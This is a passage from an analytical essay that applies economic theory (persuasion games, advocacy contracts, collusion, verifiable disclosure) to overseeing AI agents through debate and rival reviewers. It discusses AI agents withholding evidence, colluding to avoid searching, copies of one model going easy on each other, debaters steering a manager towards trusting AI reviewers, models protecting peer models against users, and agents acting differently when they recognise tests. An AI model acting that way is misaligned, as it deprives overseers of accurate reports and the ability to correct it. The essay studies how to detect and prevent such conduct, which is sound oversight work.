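In all three versions the agents have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show why with an example in which a prosecutor's and a defense attorney's preferences add up exactly to the judge's. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense attorney makes half of the guilty defendants look the same as the innocent ones, which leaves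 the judge just willing to acquit the whole group. The judge then averages 5/3, compared with 2 under full information, and she could get the same 5/3 by convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer. So a manager who buys two agents whose developers never considered each other may gain nothing from their opposed biases.

### A bias that all the agents share

Suppose each drug maker also loses 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes nothing. For a mild patient, "no drug" is now worth 0.4 to every maker. Makers B and C still dislike seeing drug A prescribed, but they get 0.45 from it, so they no longer want the doctor to know which patients are mild. All three keep quiet, the doctor gives everyone drug A, and she gets 0.6 instead of 0.65. The makers don't have to collude, since none of them would gain by speaking up.

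No choice of weights fixes this. Every maker values "no drug" at 0.3 less than the doctor does, so any weighted average of the makers does too. The constant c can spread the error over the other options, but ε is still at least 0.15. The guarantee is then at most 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35, which is worse than the 0.6 she would get by ignoring all three makers.

Averaging removes only the part of each agent's bias that the other agents' biases offset. Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim at the user's preferences and miss independently. With k agents, the condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

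k > ln(2 × actions × states / δ) / (2ε²).

For 10 actions, 100 states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 530 agents. Fewer may be enough, but independence seems to me the harder requirement. Developers train models on much the same text with similar methods. If raters everywhere prefer confident answers, for example, every model will learn to sound too confident, and adding more models trained the same way would not help.

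### Does the condition hold for real models?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of models can come closer to a target than any single model. For 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, they asked GPT-4.1 mini to answer as an ordinary person with common sense, and used its scores as the "human" preferences. They then reworded that prompt 100 ways to simulate imperfectly aligned agents. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single agent. On MovieLens, where the target was the average rating real people gave each film, the reduction was about 71%. They got similar results when the agents had more distinct personas, such as a utilitarian philosopher or an action-film fan.

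They also used OpinionQA, a set of US opinion polls that includes answers from nine language models. They tried to reproduce the answers of individual respondents, 50 from each of four surveys. Weighted combinations of the models consistently came closer to those answers than the best single model did.

These results support the idea that a group can contain a better match than any of its members. They are weaker evidence for the theorem's condition, because it limits the largest error over all actions and states, while the tests measured average squared error. In the ETHICS test, the target was itself a model's output, and the agents were variations on the prompt that produced it. In the MovieLens test, a plain average of the agents did worse than the best single agent, which we would not expect if their errors were independent and centered on human opinion, so the rewordings probably shared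 some error.

None of these agents was trying to influence anyone. To study agents that do, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria of the game in which the user picks one agent, using small tables of preferences for up to six agents. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. Adding a second agent usually helped a lot. Because the agents were just tables of numbers and a program worked out their best moves, these results show how far the user can exceed the theorem's bound, but not how language models would play.

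Larger games may be too hard for anyone to solve. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, studied experts who each commit to a policy for what to reveal. They proved that finding one expert's best policy is NP-hard even with only one other expert, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general. If agents never reach an equilibrium, a guarantee that holds in every equilibrium may not apply to them.

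### Agents that care only about winning

A weighted average of the agents' preferences can match the principal's only if the agents care at least a little about what she wants. Suppose the delegate wants the new version released and the rival wants it blocked, whether or not it is safe. Their payoffs always add up to the same number, so their average does not depend on safety, and Collina and colleagues' condition fails badly.

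Under different assumptions, the manager can still learn everything from two experts whose interests are exactly opposed. In Ravindran and Cui's *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2022), the experts choose tests at the same time, and the manager sees how each test works and what it finds. The paper shows that when she has finitely many actions, except in special cases, every equilibrium reveals the state if and only if a different action is best in each state. If the same action is best in two states, she may be unable to tell those states apart, but she loses nothing by that.

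The earlier example shows why. The delegate's test passed every safe version and a third of the unsafe ones, which got two thirds of all versions released. If the rival adds a test that raises an alarm for every unsafe version and 99% of the safe ones, the alarm is barely informative. But after a pass and an alarm, the manager is only 74.8% sure that the version is safe, just short of the 75% she needs. She therefore releases only when there is no alarm, which is 0.5% of the time. The delegate would have done far better with a test that revealed whether each version was safe, because the manager would then release the safe half whatever alarms the rival raised.

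Each side can exploit any doubt the other leaves, so both do best to leave none. Exactly opposed experts are ideal here, although Battaglini's method fails with them. The difference is that these experts commit to tests and can't hide or fake the results.

Ravindran and Cui also show that when the experts' interests are almost exactly opposed, every equilibrium is usually close to full revelation. In a larger panel, only some subset of the experts needs to have exactly opposed interests. They advise a decision-maker who can add one more expert to choose the one who disagrees most with those she already has.

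### When competition makes things worse

Agents that compete without being opposed in this way can reveal less than agents that cooperate. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies, each of which can either reveal how well its drug works or reveal nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to work well.

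If neither company reveals its results, each sells to 25% of customers. If both reveal them, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals its results alone sells to 20% while its competitor sells to 40%, because its drug will probably turn out to be bad and the customers who always buy will switch to the competitor. Each company therefore does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and customers learn nothing. If the two companies merged, they would reveal everything.

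The problem disappears if each company can also test its competitor's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the experts want, if and only if each expert can, on its own, turn whatever the others reveal into any more informative result that the group could produce. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016) shows that this condition holds when experts can run any test, including tests whose results depend on the other experts' results.

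Two coding agents that each report on their own version of the payment service are in the same position as the two silent companies. To avoid this, the manager should give the rival access to the delegate's code and test server and let it run its own tests there.

Gentzkow and Kamenica make two other assumptions that matter for AI agents. The first is that no expert can drown out the others with useless messages, but a language model could easily flood a busy manager with them. The second is that experts move simultaneously. If experts take turns, each may withhold something it would like the principal to know, because disclosing it would provoke the others into revealing more.

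### What the principal keeps with only one agent

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, work out how well the principal does with a misaligned agent that has no competitors. The state is a list of yes-or-no facts, and the principal wants to guess as many of them correctly as possible. The agent wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible, and it commits in advance to what it will reveal.

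Suppose the facts are whether each module of the payment service is safe, and each module has a 30% chance of being safe, independently of the others. With no advice, the manager guesses "unsafe" every time and is right 70% of the time. The delegate's best plan is to approve every safe module and three sevenths of the unsafe ones. It approves 60% of modules, and half of those are safe, which is just enough for the manager to follow its advice. She is right about half of the approved modules and all of the others, so her accuracy is 30% + 40% = 70%, the same as with no advice.

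Yachbes and Tardos prove that this always happens when the facts are independent. When the facts are related, the agent sometimes can't mislead the manager about one without informing her about another, so she may gain something. In one of their examples, with six facts, her score rises by about 26%. An agent that pursues its own interest optimally closes at most half of the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one, which would raise her score from 70% to 85%. Her score therefore never rises by more than half of its unaided value. She is only guaranteed to do no worse than she would without the agent.

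### Rewarding two agents for agreeing

So far the agents' preferences have been fixed. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, let the principal set part of each agent's reward, and in one of their examples she uses the difference between two agents' actions to cancel biases she doesn't know. (The same paper covers peer scoring and oversight by weaker monitors, which raise separate questions.)

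Each agent sees the state θ and takes its own action. The principal wants both actions to equal θ, so her loss is (a₁ − θ)² + (a₂ − θ)². Agent i would like its action to be θ + bᵢ. The principal knows neither bias, but everyone knows that the biases lie on a particular decreasing curve, b₂ = f(b₁), which passes through the origin. So the further above θ one agent wants its action to be, the further below θ the other wants its own.

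The simplest such curve is b₂ = −b₁. In that case their scheme adds the same term to both agents' rewards,

−½(1/η − 1)(a₂ − a₁)²,

where η is a small positive number that the principal chooses. For η below 1 this is a penalty for disagreeing, and she can calculate it without knowing θ.

Let b₁ = 1, b₂ = −1 and η = 0.1. Without the penalty, the agents choose θ + 1 and θ − 1, and her loss is 2. With it, each agent trades off its own bias against a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference. Agent 1 settles on θ + 0.1 and agent 2 on θ − 0.1. At that point, a small step towards agent 1's favorite action gains it exactly as much as the extra disagreement costs it, and the same is true for agent 2. The principal's loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. In general it is

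(η²/2)(b₂ − b₁)²,

so she can make it as small as she likes by reducing η.

For other curves the two agents need different rewards, but the idea is the same. In equilibrium, the difference between the actions, divided by η, equals b₂ − b₁. In the previous section, the manager could infer from the gap between two reports how far apart the biases were, but not how much bias the agents shared. Here the difference determines both biases, because only one pair on a decreasing curve has any given difference. The rewards can therefore offset both biases without anyone having to report them.

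If the principal is wrong about the curve, the penalty still makes the agents agree, but on the wrong action. Suppose she uses the scheme for b₂ = −b₁ when the biases are really 1 and −0.5. The agents choose θ + 0.325 and θ + 0.175, and her loss is about 0.14. Reducing η further brings both actions to θ + 0.25, where 0.25 is the average of the two biases. Her loss never falls below 0.125, but this is still well below the 1.25 she would lose without the penalty. But if both biases are 1, both agents choose θ + 1 and incur no penalty, and her loss is 2, the same as without the scheme.

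Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that no such reward achieves the ideal result when the biases could be any pair of numbers, and they leave open which reward would then be best. The scheme also relies on both agents seeing θ exactly. If each saw it with its own error, a steep penalty for disagreement would probably push them towards what each expected the other to choose, such as the usual answer to questions of that kind, and away from what they had observed.

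## Opposition by assignment: paying agents to win

Most of the experts discussed so far had fixed preferences, and the manager had to hope that those preferences clashed usefully. In a debate between AI agents, the developer can create the clash by rewarding one agent when the judge accepts the delegate's answer and the other when the judge rejects it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the best-known economic argument for such opposition. The argument applies even to agents with no view about the decision, because the aim is to make them look for evidence they don't yet have.

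### Why one agent won't investigate both sides

Tirole (1993) works through a small version of the argument in *The Internal Organization of Government*. Suppose the new version of the payment service is on trial with a few customers. The manager can release it to everyone, withdraw it, or leave the trial running. There may be evidence for a full release, such as a log showing that the old version overcharges people. There may also be evidence for withdrawal, such as a refund that the new version loses. If she sees only one kind of evidence, she acts on it. If she sees both or neither, she leaves the trial running.

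Looking for either kind of evidence costs an agent K and succeeds with probability x, say 0.6. The manager can't pay for evidence directly, so she bases pay on her final decision. Suppose she hires one agent and pays it a bonus w if the trial ends, in either direction, and nothing if it continues. An agent that looks on one side collects the bonus 60% of the time. An agent that looks on both sides collects it only when exactly one search succeeds, because opposing findings cancel each other. That happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so the second search lowers the agent's chance of getting the bonus.

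In general, looking on the other side as well changes the agent's expected profit by

2x(1 − x)w − xw − K = x(1 − 2x)w − K.

When x is above a half, this expression is negative, and a bigger bonus makes it more negative. It is negative even when K is zero, so an AI agent that doesn't dislike work would have the same problem. Tirole's result also covers unequal bonuses. If x is below a half, the manager can get both searches from one agent, but she has to overpay. At x = 0.4 she needs a bonus of 12.5K, and pays 6K on average for searches that cost 2K.

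With two agents, she can pay one only for a full release and the other only for a withdrawal. Each wins when its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens with probability x(1 − x), or 0.24 when x is 0.6. A bonus of K/(x(1 − x)), about 4.2K, therefore just covers each agent's search cost on average. An agent that doesn't search earns nothing, and she pays 2K on average in total, the least she could pay for two searches.

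All this assumes that she can't pay for the evidence itself. If she could, a single agent earning K/x for each item would do just as well. Tirole rules this out because evidence is often hard to describe in a contract before anyone has found it. A lawyer's fee, for example, may depend on winning the case but not on the quality of the arguments. He admits that this is an overstatement, since people who watch a decision closely remember who made a good case. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones even when pay can depend on the information they provide. A developer who could reliably grade every objection would have less need for two agents, but often she can base pay only on the verdict.

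### What the advocates keep back

So far the agents have shown the manager everything they found. If a single agent can hide evidence, a large enough bonus will get it to look for evidence on both sides after all, because it can throw away one of two conflicting findings. But then the evidence it shows her may be only part of what it found. Suppose it earns slightly more for a release, and so shows her evidence for release whenever it has some. When it does, there is a 60% chance that it also found evidence for withdrawal.

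Advocates also hide evidence. While looking for reasons to release the new version, the delegate may come across the lost refund, which it has no reason to mention. If the rival's own search finds nothing, the manager leaves the trial running when she should have withdrawn the version. An impartial agent would have had some incentive to tell her. For this reason, Tirole expects two advocates to leave too many decisions at the status quo, while he expects a single agent to push through too many changes. The loss from using advocates is small if the rival usually finds what the delegate has hidden, and large if only the delegate could have seen it.

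### Debate's reward as a contract

Under Tirole's contract, neither advocate earns anything if the trial continues. This causes a problem when evidence comes out during the argument, as it does in a debate. If the delegate finds its evidence early, the rival can no longer get the version withdrawn. At best it can find evidence of its own and bring the manager back to continuing the trial, which pays nothing, so it stops looking.

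*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) derives the cheapest contract that keeps both agents searching for two rounds. The contract pays an agent 2K/x̂ if it wins, K/x̂ if the trial continues, and nothing if it loses, where x̂ is the probability that a further search succeeds after an unsuccessful one.

These payments add up to 2K/x̂ whatever the manager decides, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Debate uses the same reward, with a draw counting as half a win. Finding evidence moves the decision one step in an agent's favor, either from a loss to a draw or from a draw to a win, and both steps are worth K/x̂. An agent therefore has the same incentive to search regardless of what its opponent has found. If the judge has to name a winner, flipping a coin when the sides are evenly matched gives the same incentives as a draw, although the manager would presumably rather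 continue the trial.

The contract costs more than Tirole's. Suppose that evidence for a given side exists 80% of the time, and that a search finds existing evidence 75% of the time. The first search then succeeds 60% of the time. If it fails, the chance that evidence exists drops to 50%, so x̂ is 0.375. Each agent earns 2.67K on average for searches that cost it 1.4K, partly because agents get paid in a draw even if they found nothing.

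Beniers and colleagues show that if the agents search in turn, the manager no longer has to pay an agent for a draw that it did nothing to bring about. The delegate searches first and reports. If it has evidence, she pays the rival K/x for bringing her back to the trial. If it has none, she pays the rival K/x for getting the version withdrawn. Searching in turn takes longer, or allows less searching in the same time. It suits a manager who already has the delegate's report, and she rewards the rival for how far it moves her from that report.

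### Do models act on an assigned payoff?

None of these contracts works unless the agents try to earn the reward. A language model that reads about a bonus in its prompt doesn't receive anything, and it may or may not behave as if it did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested something close to this in the benchmark that put models in the role of Crawford and Sobel's expert. Each model saw the state θ, its own bias and the payoff rule, and sent one message. The tests used five biases, from 0 to 0.12, and three versions of the prompt: one neutral, one telling the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stressing honesty. Each combination covered the same 200 states. A statistical decoder acted as the principal, estimating θ from each message after being trained on the others.

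The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, which is the action that would give them the highest payoff. That would work on a principal who believes whatever she reads, but the decoder learned to subtract the exaggeration. An expert who reasoned as the theory assumes would have been vague instead. At a bias of 0.12, the decoder's average squared error was 0.010, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium. Telling the models to maximize their payoff made almost no difference.

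Some of the models may not have understood the game. When asked which actions the two sides would prefer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed all 15 checks, GPT-4o passed 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed 10, and Llama 3.3 70B passed only one. Llama may have just been repeating the number it saw. But Claude, which clearly understood, was also the most informative of the four, with an average score of 0.97. (People in similar experiments also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.)

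So a prompt that tells the rival it wins if the manager withdraws the version is probably a weak way to create an opponent. It may well change which side the model argues for, but the benchmark couldn't test whether the model would also search harder, because the models were given θ without having to search for it. Training a model on actual verdicts is much closer to what the economic argument requires. However, it might also remove the habit of saying nearly everything, which made these four models so useful as advisers.

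### Winning honestly for another purpose

If training works and both agents care about winning, they are opposed over the verdict, but perhaps over nothing else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that there are usually many honest ways to win a debate, and a debater can choose among them to serve some other aim. In their example, a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe can select evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance as the cause, even though nobody asked about the cause.

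They write a debater's payoff as W + λV, where W is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, V is whatever else it wants from the exchange, and λ is how much it cares about that. The two debaters' values of W always add up to 1, but their values of V don't have to cancel out. Suppose both agents would like the manager to rely more on AI reviewers and less on human ones. The delegate can argue truthfully that the new version is safe, and pick examples in which human reviewers made the mistakes. The rival gains nothing by pointing this out, since the choice of examples doesn't affect the verdict and the rival also wants the manager to rely more on AI reviewers. Both agents share this bias, just as the drug makers share a dislike of prescribing nothing, and rewarding the agents for beating each other doesn't remove it.

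Holland and colleagues show how much of this is possible in a formal model of debate. The debater supports its claim with a long series of probability estimates, and its opponent can challenge any estimate that is too far off. If the debater tilts every estimate up or down depending on some hidden fact, by an amount too small to challenge, its chance of winning hardly changes. But the transcript's information about that fact grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the tilt, until the transcript reveals a substantial share of it. If the debater halves the tilt, it needs about four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount.

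A partial remedy is to let the opponent also challenge the average error over many rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can reveal a tilt about a tenth as large. In their model, a debater with a true claim and no tilt still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose tilt is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The opponent now gains by exposing the tilt because it affects the verdict. However, the judge has to do more checking, and the remedy targets a steady tilt in numerical estimates. How anyone would measure the average slant of a set of true anecdotes about human reviewers is much less clear.

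The model shows that a debater with another aim could pursue it, but not that current AI systems have such aims. Extra information also isn't always harmful, since the bridge's owner, for example, may be glad to hear about the maintenance.

### Side agreements

The contracts above also assume that the agents don't make deals with each other. Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that coalitions within an organization can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and communication within the hierarchy. For example, suppose the delegate gains 10 if the new version goes out, and the rival earns 4 for an objection that stops it. The delegate can offer the rival 7 to keep quiet, and both come out ahead. If the rival earned 10 for the objection, no offer would leave both better off. Debate's reward rules out such deals automatically, because the winner gains exactly what the loser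 loses, so a deal about the verdict leaves nothing to share.

But the agents can also collude on effort. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish an agreement to misreport what a supervisor has found from an agreement that the supervisor won't look. Under the contract that pays both agents for a draw, agents that both stop searching still collect the full 2K/x̂ between them and save the cost of searching. Tirole's contract is vulnerable too. At x = 0.6, the advocates only break even when both search. If only one searches, they have 1.5K to share, and in effect they become the single agent that the manager was trying to avoid.

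If the bonus is a little above the minimum, such a deal needs enforcement, because each agent would gain by promising not to look and then looking anyway. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, note that earlier theory in effect assumed either that agents can't enforce such promises or that the principal can prevent them for free. They study agents who can talk and collude but still hide information from each other. This makes colluding harder, because each agent may have reason to mislead its partner as well as the principal.

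Even so, in a later model where the agents' private information is positively correlated, Laffont and Martimort (2000) find in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* that the principal's best collusion-resistant contract is less efficient than what she could achieve without collusion. This loss shrinks towards zero as the correlation becomes almost perfect. *Modeling collusion as an informed principal problem* describes a case in which collusion causes her no loss. In that case, the agents can collude only after accepting or rejecting her offer, and she uses a version of the contract in which each agent's best report does not depend on the other's report.

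A developer can create some of these obstacles for AI agents. She can cut off private channels between them, erase their memories between debates, and make a successful objection worth as much to the rival as it costs the delegate. Two copies of the same model are still a difficult case. They may not need to exchange messages, because each can expect the other to reason as it does, and they have few secrets from each other about how they reason. They may also meet thousands of times in training, which gives them plenty of opportunity to settle into going easy on each other if that saves both of them something. Models from different developers would probably find this harder. (They may also be less likely to miss the same faults, which is a separate advantage.)

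Some evidence suggests that models care what happens to other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) found that frontier models acted to protect another model, against their users' goals, without being told to. Those models weren't trained to win against the models they protected, so the finding doesn't show that agents trained to beat each other would hold back. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a rival is indifferent to the delegate unless someone gives it a reason to care.

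How much this matters depends on what the rival cares about. Suppose it counts each unit of the delegate's reward as worth s units of its own. If the total reward is fixed at S and the rival earns r, its payoff is

r + s(S − r) = sS + (1 − s)r.

With s = 0.5, the rival still wants to win, but winning is worth half as much to it, so it stops searching sooner. A larger reward can make up for that. A rival that cares whether the delegate stays in service is more worrying, because that concern does not depend on the debate's reward. If the manager shuts down agents whose reports fail, a successful objection also gets the delegate shut down. A rival that argued hard in training, where nothing happened to the loser, might then not report a serious fault.

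### Checking that two agents are opposed

Lively disagreement between agents is weak evidence that they are opposed, because colluding agents could argue at length about variable names and never mention the lost refund. Agreement isn't evidence of collusion, since a rival that finds nothing wrong should agree.

A better test is to plant faults and see which ones the rival reports. Suppose the manager puts 100 faults into old versions of the payment service. With no report to contest, the rival's model finds 70 of them. When it contests the delegate's report with the same tools and time, it mentions only 40. It could evidently have found 30 more, so she should ask why it didn't report them. The change of prompt might account for some of them. To check, she could tell the rival in some runs that a person wrote the code and in others that a copy of itself did. If it reports fewer faults when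 told that a copy wrote the code, the reward has not made it a proper opponent of the delegate.

She can also vary the incentives. If an agent responds to its reward, it should argue equally hard for release and withdrawal when she swaps the sides, and it should search more when winning is worth more. To test for side agreements, she could pose as the delegate and offer the rival a deal, or open a private channel between the two agents and see whether serious objections become rarer. The rival's behavior should stay the same when it learns that the loser will be shut down. These tests need to look like ordinary work, because an agent that recognizes a test may object more diligently than it would to a live release.

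Passing them would show that the agents are opposed over the verdict. To test whether they are opposed over anything else she cares about, such as how far she comes to rely on AI reviewers, she would need to plant arguments that steer her on that issue in the delegate's case and see whether the rival points out the steering. A rival whose reward depends only on the verdict has no reason to point it out.

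## Verifiable evidence: statements that can be withheld but not faked

A rival rewarded for winning may object whether or not its objection is sound, so the manager needs a way to tell which objections are sound. Verifiable evidence can give her one, and in some cases it makes the rival unnecessary.

### Why silence looks bad

Suppose a test suite runs on a server the delegate can't alter and grades each version of the payment service from 1 to 5, with all five grades equally likely. The manager releases a grade 5 version to all customers, a grade 4 version to 80% of them, and so on down to 20% for grade 1. If she doesn't know the grade, she bases the release on the average grade she expects. The delegate always wants the widest possible release. It can show her the grade or withhold it, but it can't show her a different one.

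At first the manager might take silence to mean an average version, grade 3, and release it to 60% of customers. A delegate with a 4 or a 5 would then show its grade. Silence would now mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so she should cut the release to 40%. A delegate with a 3 then does better by showing its grade, which leaves only 1 and 2. A delegate with a 2 would rather show it than have her assume 1.5. Only a delegate with a 1 would stay silent, so the manager can tell the grade even when the delegate doesn't show it.

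Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the general result with a shorter argument, which he credits to Grossman. The delegate can always show the exact grade, so in equilibrium the manager never underestimates a version. Her estimates must also be right on average, so she can't overestimate either, and every estimate is correct. Vague evidence doesn't help the delegate, because if the manager sees proof only that the grade is at least 3, she concludes that it is 3.

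This argument works only if the manager knows that the delegate has a grade to show. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes verification to an extreme, because the decision-maker can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Suppose instead that the server fails to produce a grade 20% of the time and the delegate can't prove that this happened, so silence might be innocent. In equilibrium the delegate hides 1s and 2s, and the manager takes silence to mean an average grade of 2.08, which is just high enough to make hiding a 2 worthwhile. This is unfair to a delegate with an excellent version and a broken server, because its version is released to about 42% of customers instead of all of them.

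Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts a salesman could show. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favorable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If the delegate has 1,000 test results and the manager has time for 20, it will show her 20 passes. She then knows only that at least 20 of the 1,000 tests passed, which is true of almost any version.

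### How people read silence

In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) tested a very similar game on 173 participants, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Nottingham. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

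In a second version of the game, two senders each had their own number. The receiver guessed both numbers and named the sender she preferred. That sender had a 75% chance of being paid based on her guess, and the other had a 25% chance. Whichever sender was not selected earned nothing for the round.

| Sender's number | Revealed with one sender | Revealed with two senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
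| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

In theory, senders should reveal every number except possibly the 1s, but the unraveling stopped before that point in both versions. With one sender, the hidden numbers averaged 1.85 and receivers guessed 2.29. With two, the hidden numbers averaged 1.62 but receivers still guessed 2.23, so they overestimated the hidden numbers by more. Receivers underestimated how often senders with good numbers reveal them, and therefore overestimated the chance that a silent sender had one.

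Receivers still earned more with two senders, because they saw more of the numbers. When only one sender revealed a number, receivers nearly always preferred that sender, which gave both senders a reason to reveal theirs. The manager might get a similar benefit by telling two coding agents that she will favor whichever shows its grades. But the Nottingham senders had separate numbers, so neither could reveal what the other was hiding, whereas a rival with access to the delegate's test results can reveal the ones the delegate withholds.

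### What opposed interests can replace

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) asks when competition between parties with verifiable information brings out the truth. If the decision-maker reasons well and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, competition may be unnecessary. If she reasons poorly or lacks this knowledge, competition is generally not enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for such reasoning ability and knowledge.

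Suppose the manager is naive and always takes silence to mean a 3. If only the delegate advises her, it hides every 1 and 2, and she releases those to 60% of customers. A second agent that also wants wide releases hides the same grades, so it doesn't help. A rival that wants narrow releases will show her every 1 and 2, while the delegate shows her every 4 and 5. Neither has a reason to show a 3, but in that case her guess is right. If she had assumed a 4 instead, the rival would have shown her the 3s too. Any wrong guess hurts one of the agents, and that agent can correct it.

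This matters even more when the manager doesn't know what evidence to expect. If she has never heard of load tests, she can't suspect that the delegate left one out, but a rival with opposed interests can show her the load test that failed.

According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of a result by Milgrom and Roberts, full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every state, some expert wants that state known. The result doesn't cover facts that both agents would rather hide, such as their own mistakes when both are AI reviewers that want the manager to rely on them more. To learn about those mistakes, the manager needs to ask for a record of them and treat a refusal with suspicion.

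### Refuting without proving

So far both agents could prove the exact grade, but often nobody can prove that much. Ordinary tests, for example, can prove that a program has a bug, since one failure is enough, but they can't prove that it has none. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) finds that surprisingly little proof is needed if the decision-maker knows that the speakers have conflicting preferences over her actions, because some speaker will then want to correct any mistaken inference she makes. *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992) had already shown that full revelation is possible with very limited proof.

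Suppose neither agent can prove that a grade is right, but either can show evidence that rules out any given wrong grade. The delegate names a grade. Either agent may then refute the current grade and name another, and the manager acts on the grade that neither refutes.

If the true grade is 2 and the delegate says 4, the rival refutes it and says 1. The delegate refutes that and says 3. The rival refutes that too, which leaves only 2 and 5, so it says 2. Neither agent can refute 2, so the manager gets the right answer. One of the agents will refute any wrong grade, because it is either too high for the rival or too low for the delegate. The manager only has to know that one agent wants a higher grade and the other wants a lower one.

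If the delegate has a long argument with many parts instead of a single grade, the rival also has to find the part that is wrong. Methods for breaking up large claims address that problem.

### Who should have to prove it

The manager could also look for evidence herself, as the judge does in an inquisitorial legal system. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares this with an adversarial procedure, in which the two parties make their cases. He finds the adversarial procedure strictly better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. It is better because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one party, and so learn something even when neither case is conclusive.

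For example, suppose half of all versions are safe. The delegate has proof of whether a version is safe 90% of the time, and the rival has it 30% of the time. The manager's own investigation would find proof 60% of the time, which is the average of the two. If she investigates alone, she has to guess about the other 40% of versions, and she guesses wrong about half of those, which is 20% of all versions.

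If she relies on the agents, the delegate proves 90% of the safe versions safe, and the rival proves 30% of the unsafe ones unsafe. When neither proves anything, she blocks the version because it is probably unsafe, since the delegate could usually have proved a safe one safe. Her only mistakes are blocking the safe versions for which the delegate had no proof, which are 5% of all versions.

The advantage comes entirely from the difference in how often the two agents have proof. If each had proof 60% of the time, the manager would be wrong about 20% of versions under either procedure. Shin's 1996 working paper of the same name adds that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, but that this is not true of the arbitrator's own information. Since the delegate usually knows more about its own work than anyone else, the manager should generally block a release unless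 the delegate can prove it is safe.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither regime is always better. Their adversarial court compares the most favorable evidence from each side, while their idealized inquisitor averages a sample. Comparing extremes can mislead the manager if one agent searches much harder than the other. If a delegate runs 10,000 tests and its rival runs 100, the delegate's best success will probably be more impressive than the rival's worst failure, even if the version is mediocre.

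### When a second agent makes the first one quieter

If showing evidence costs the agents something, adding a rival can leave the manager worse off. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies experts who each may or may not have evidence about the same question. The experts see different evidence, which is statistically independent given the true answer.

In one of their examples, each expert has an 80% chance of having evidence. That evidence is conclusive 30% of the time. Otherwise it makes one of the two possible answers only 70% likely. In the payment service case, the question is whether a version is safe, and the manager starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. Her loss is the square of the gap between her probability and the truth, so with no advice it is 0.25. The delegate wants her probability to be as high as possible. It values a rise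 from 0% to 100% at 1, and loses 0.36 if it shows evidence.

In the best equilibrium with the delegate alone, it shows all its favorable evidence, conclusive or not, and her expected loss is 0.1864. When an opposed rival joins, each agent shows only conclusive evidence, and her loss rises to 0.19. The increase is only about 2%, but one might have expected an opponent to reduce her loss substantially.

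To see why the delegate stays silent, suppose it has weak evidence that the version is safe. Without a rival, it can raise the manager's probability to 70% by showing the evidence, which is worth 0.34 after the cost. If it says nothing, her probability is about 31%, so showing the evidence is just worthwhile. Now add a rival, and suppose at first that both agents show everything they would show alone. The delegate thinks the version is probably safe, so it expects the rival to have trouble finding evidence against it and the manager to notice. The delegate can then expect her probability to average about 38% even if it says nothing, so silence is now the better choice.

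Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people disagree about how likely something is, each expects new information to bring the other closer to their own view, on average.

The effect of adding a second agent depends on whether showing or hiding evidence is costly. If both are free, each agent shows as much as it would alone, and the manager always gains from the second agent. If hiding evidence is costly, for example because an audit may uncover it, each agent shows more than it would alone. Lowering the cost of showing evidence can also leave the manager worse off. In the example above, raising that cost from 0.36 to 0.38 allows an equilibrium in which the manager does as well with two agents as she did with one.

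A developer who penalizes debaters for long answers unintentionally penalizes them for showing evidence. It would be safer to let debaters show evidence without a penalty, keep the full logs, and penalize them when a random audit finds that they withheld something important.

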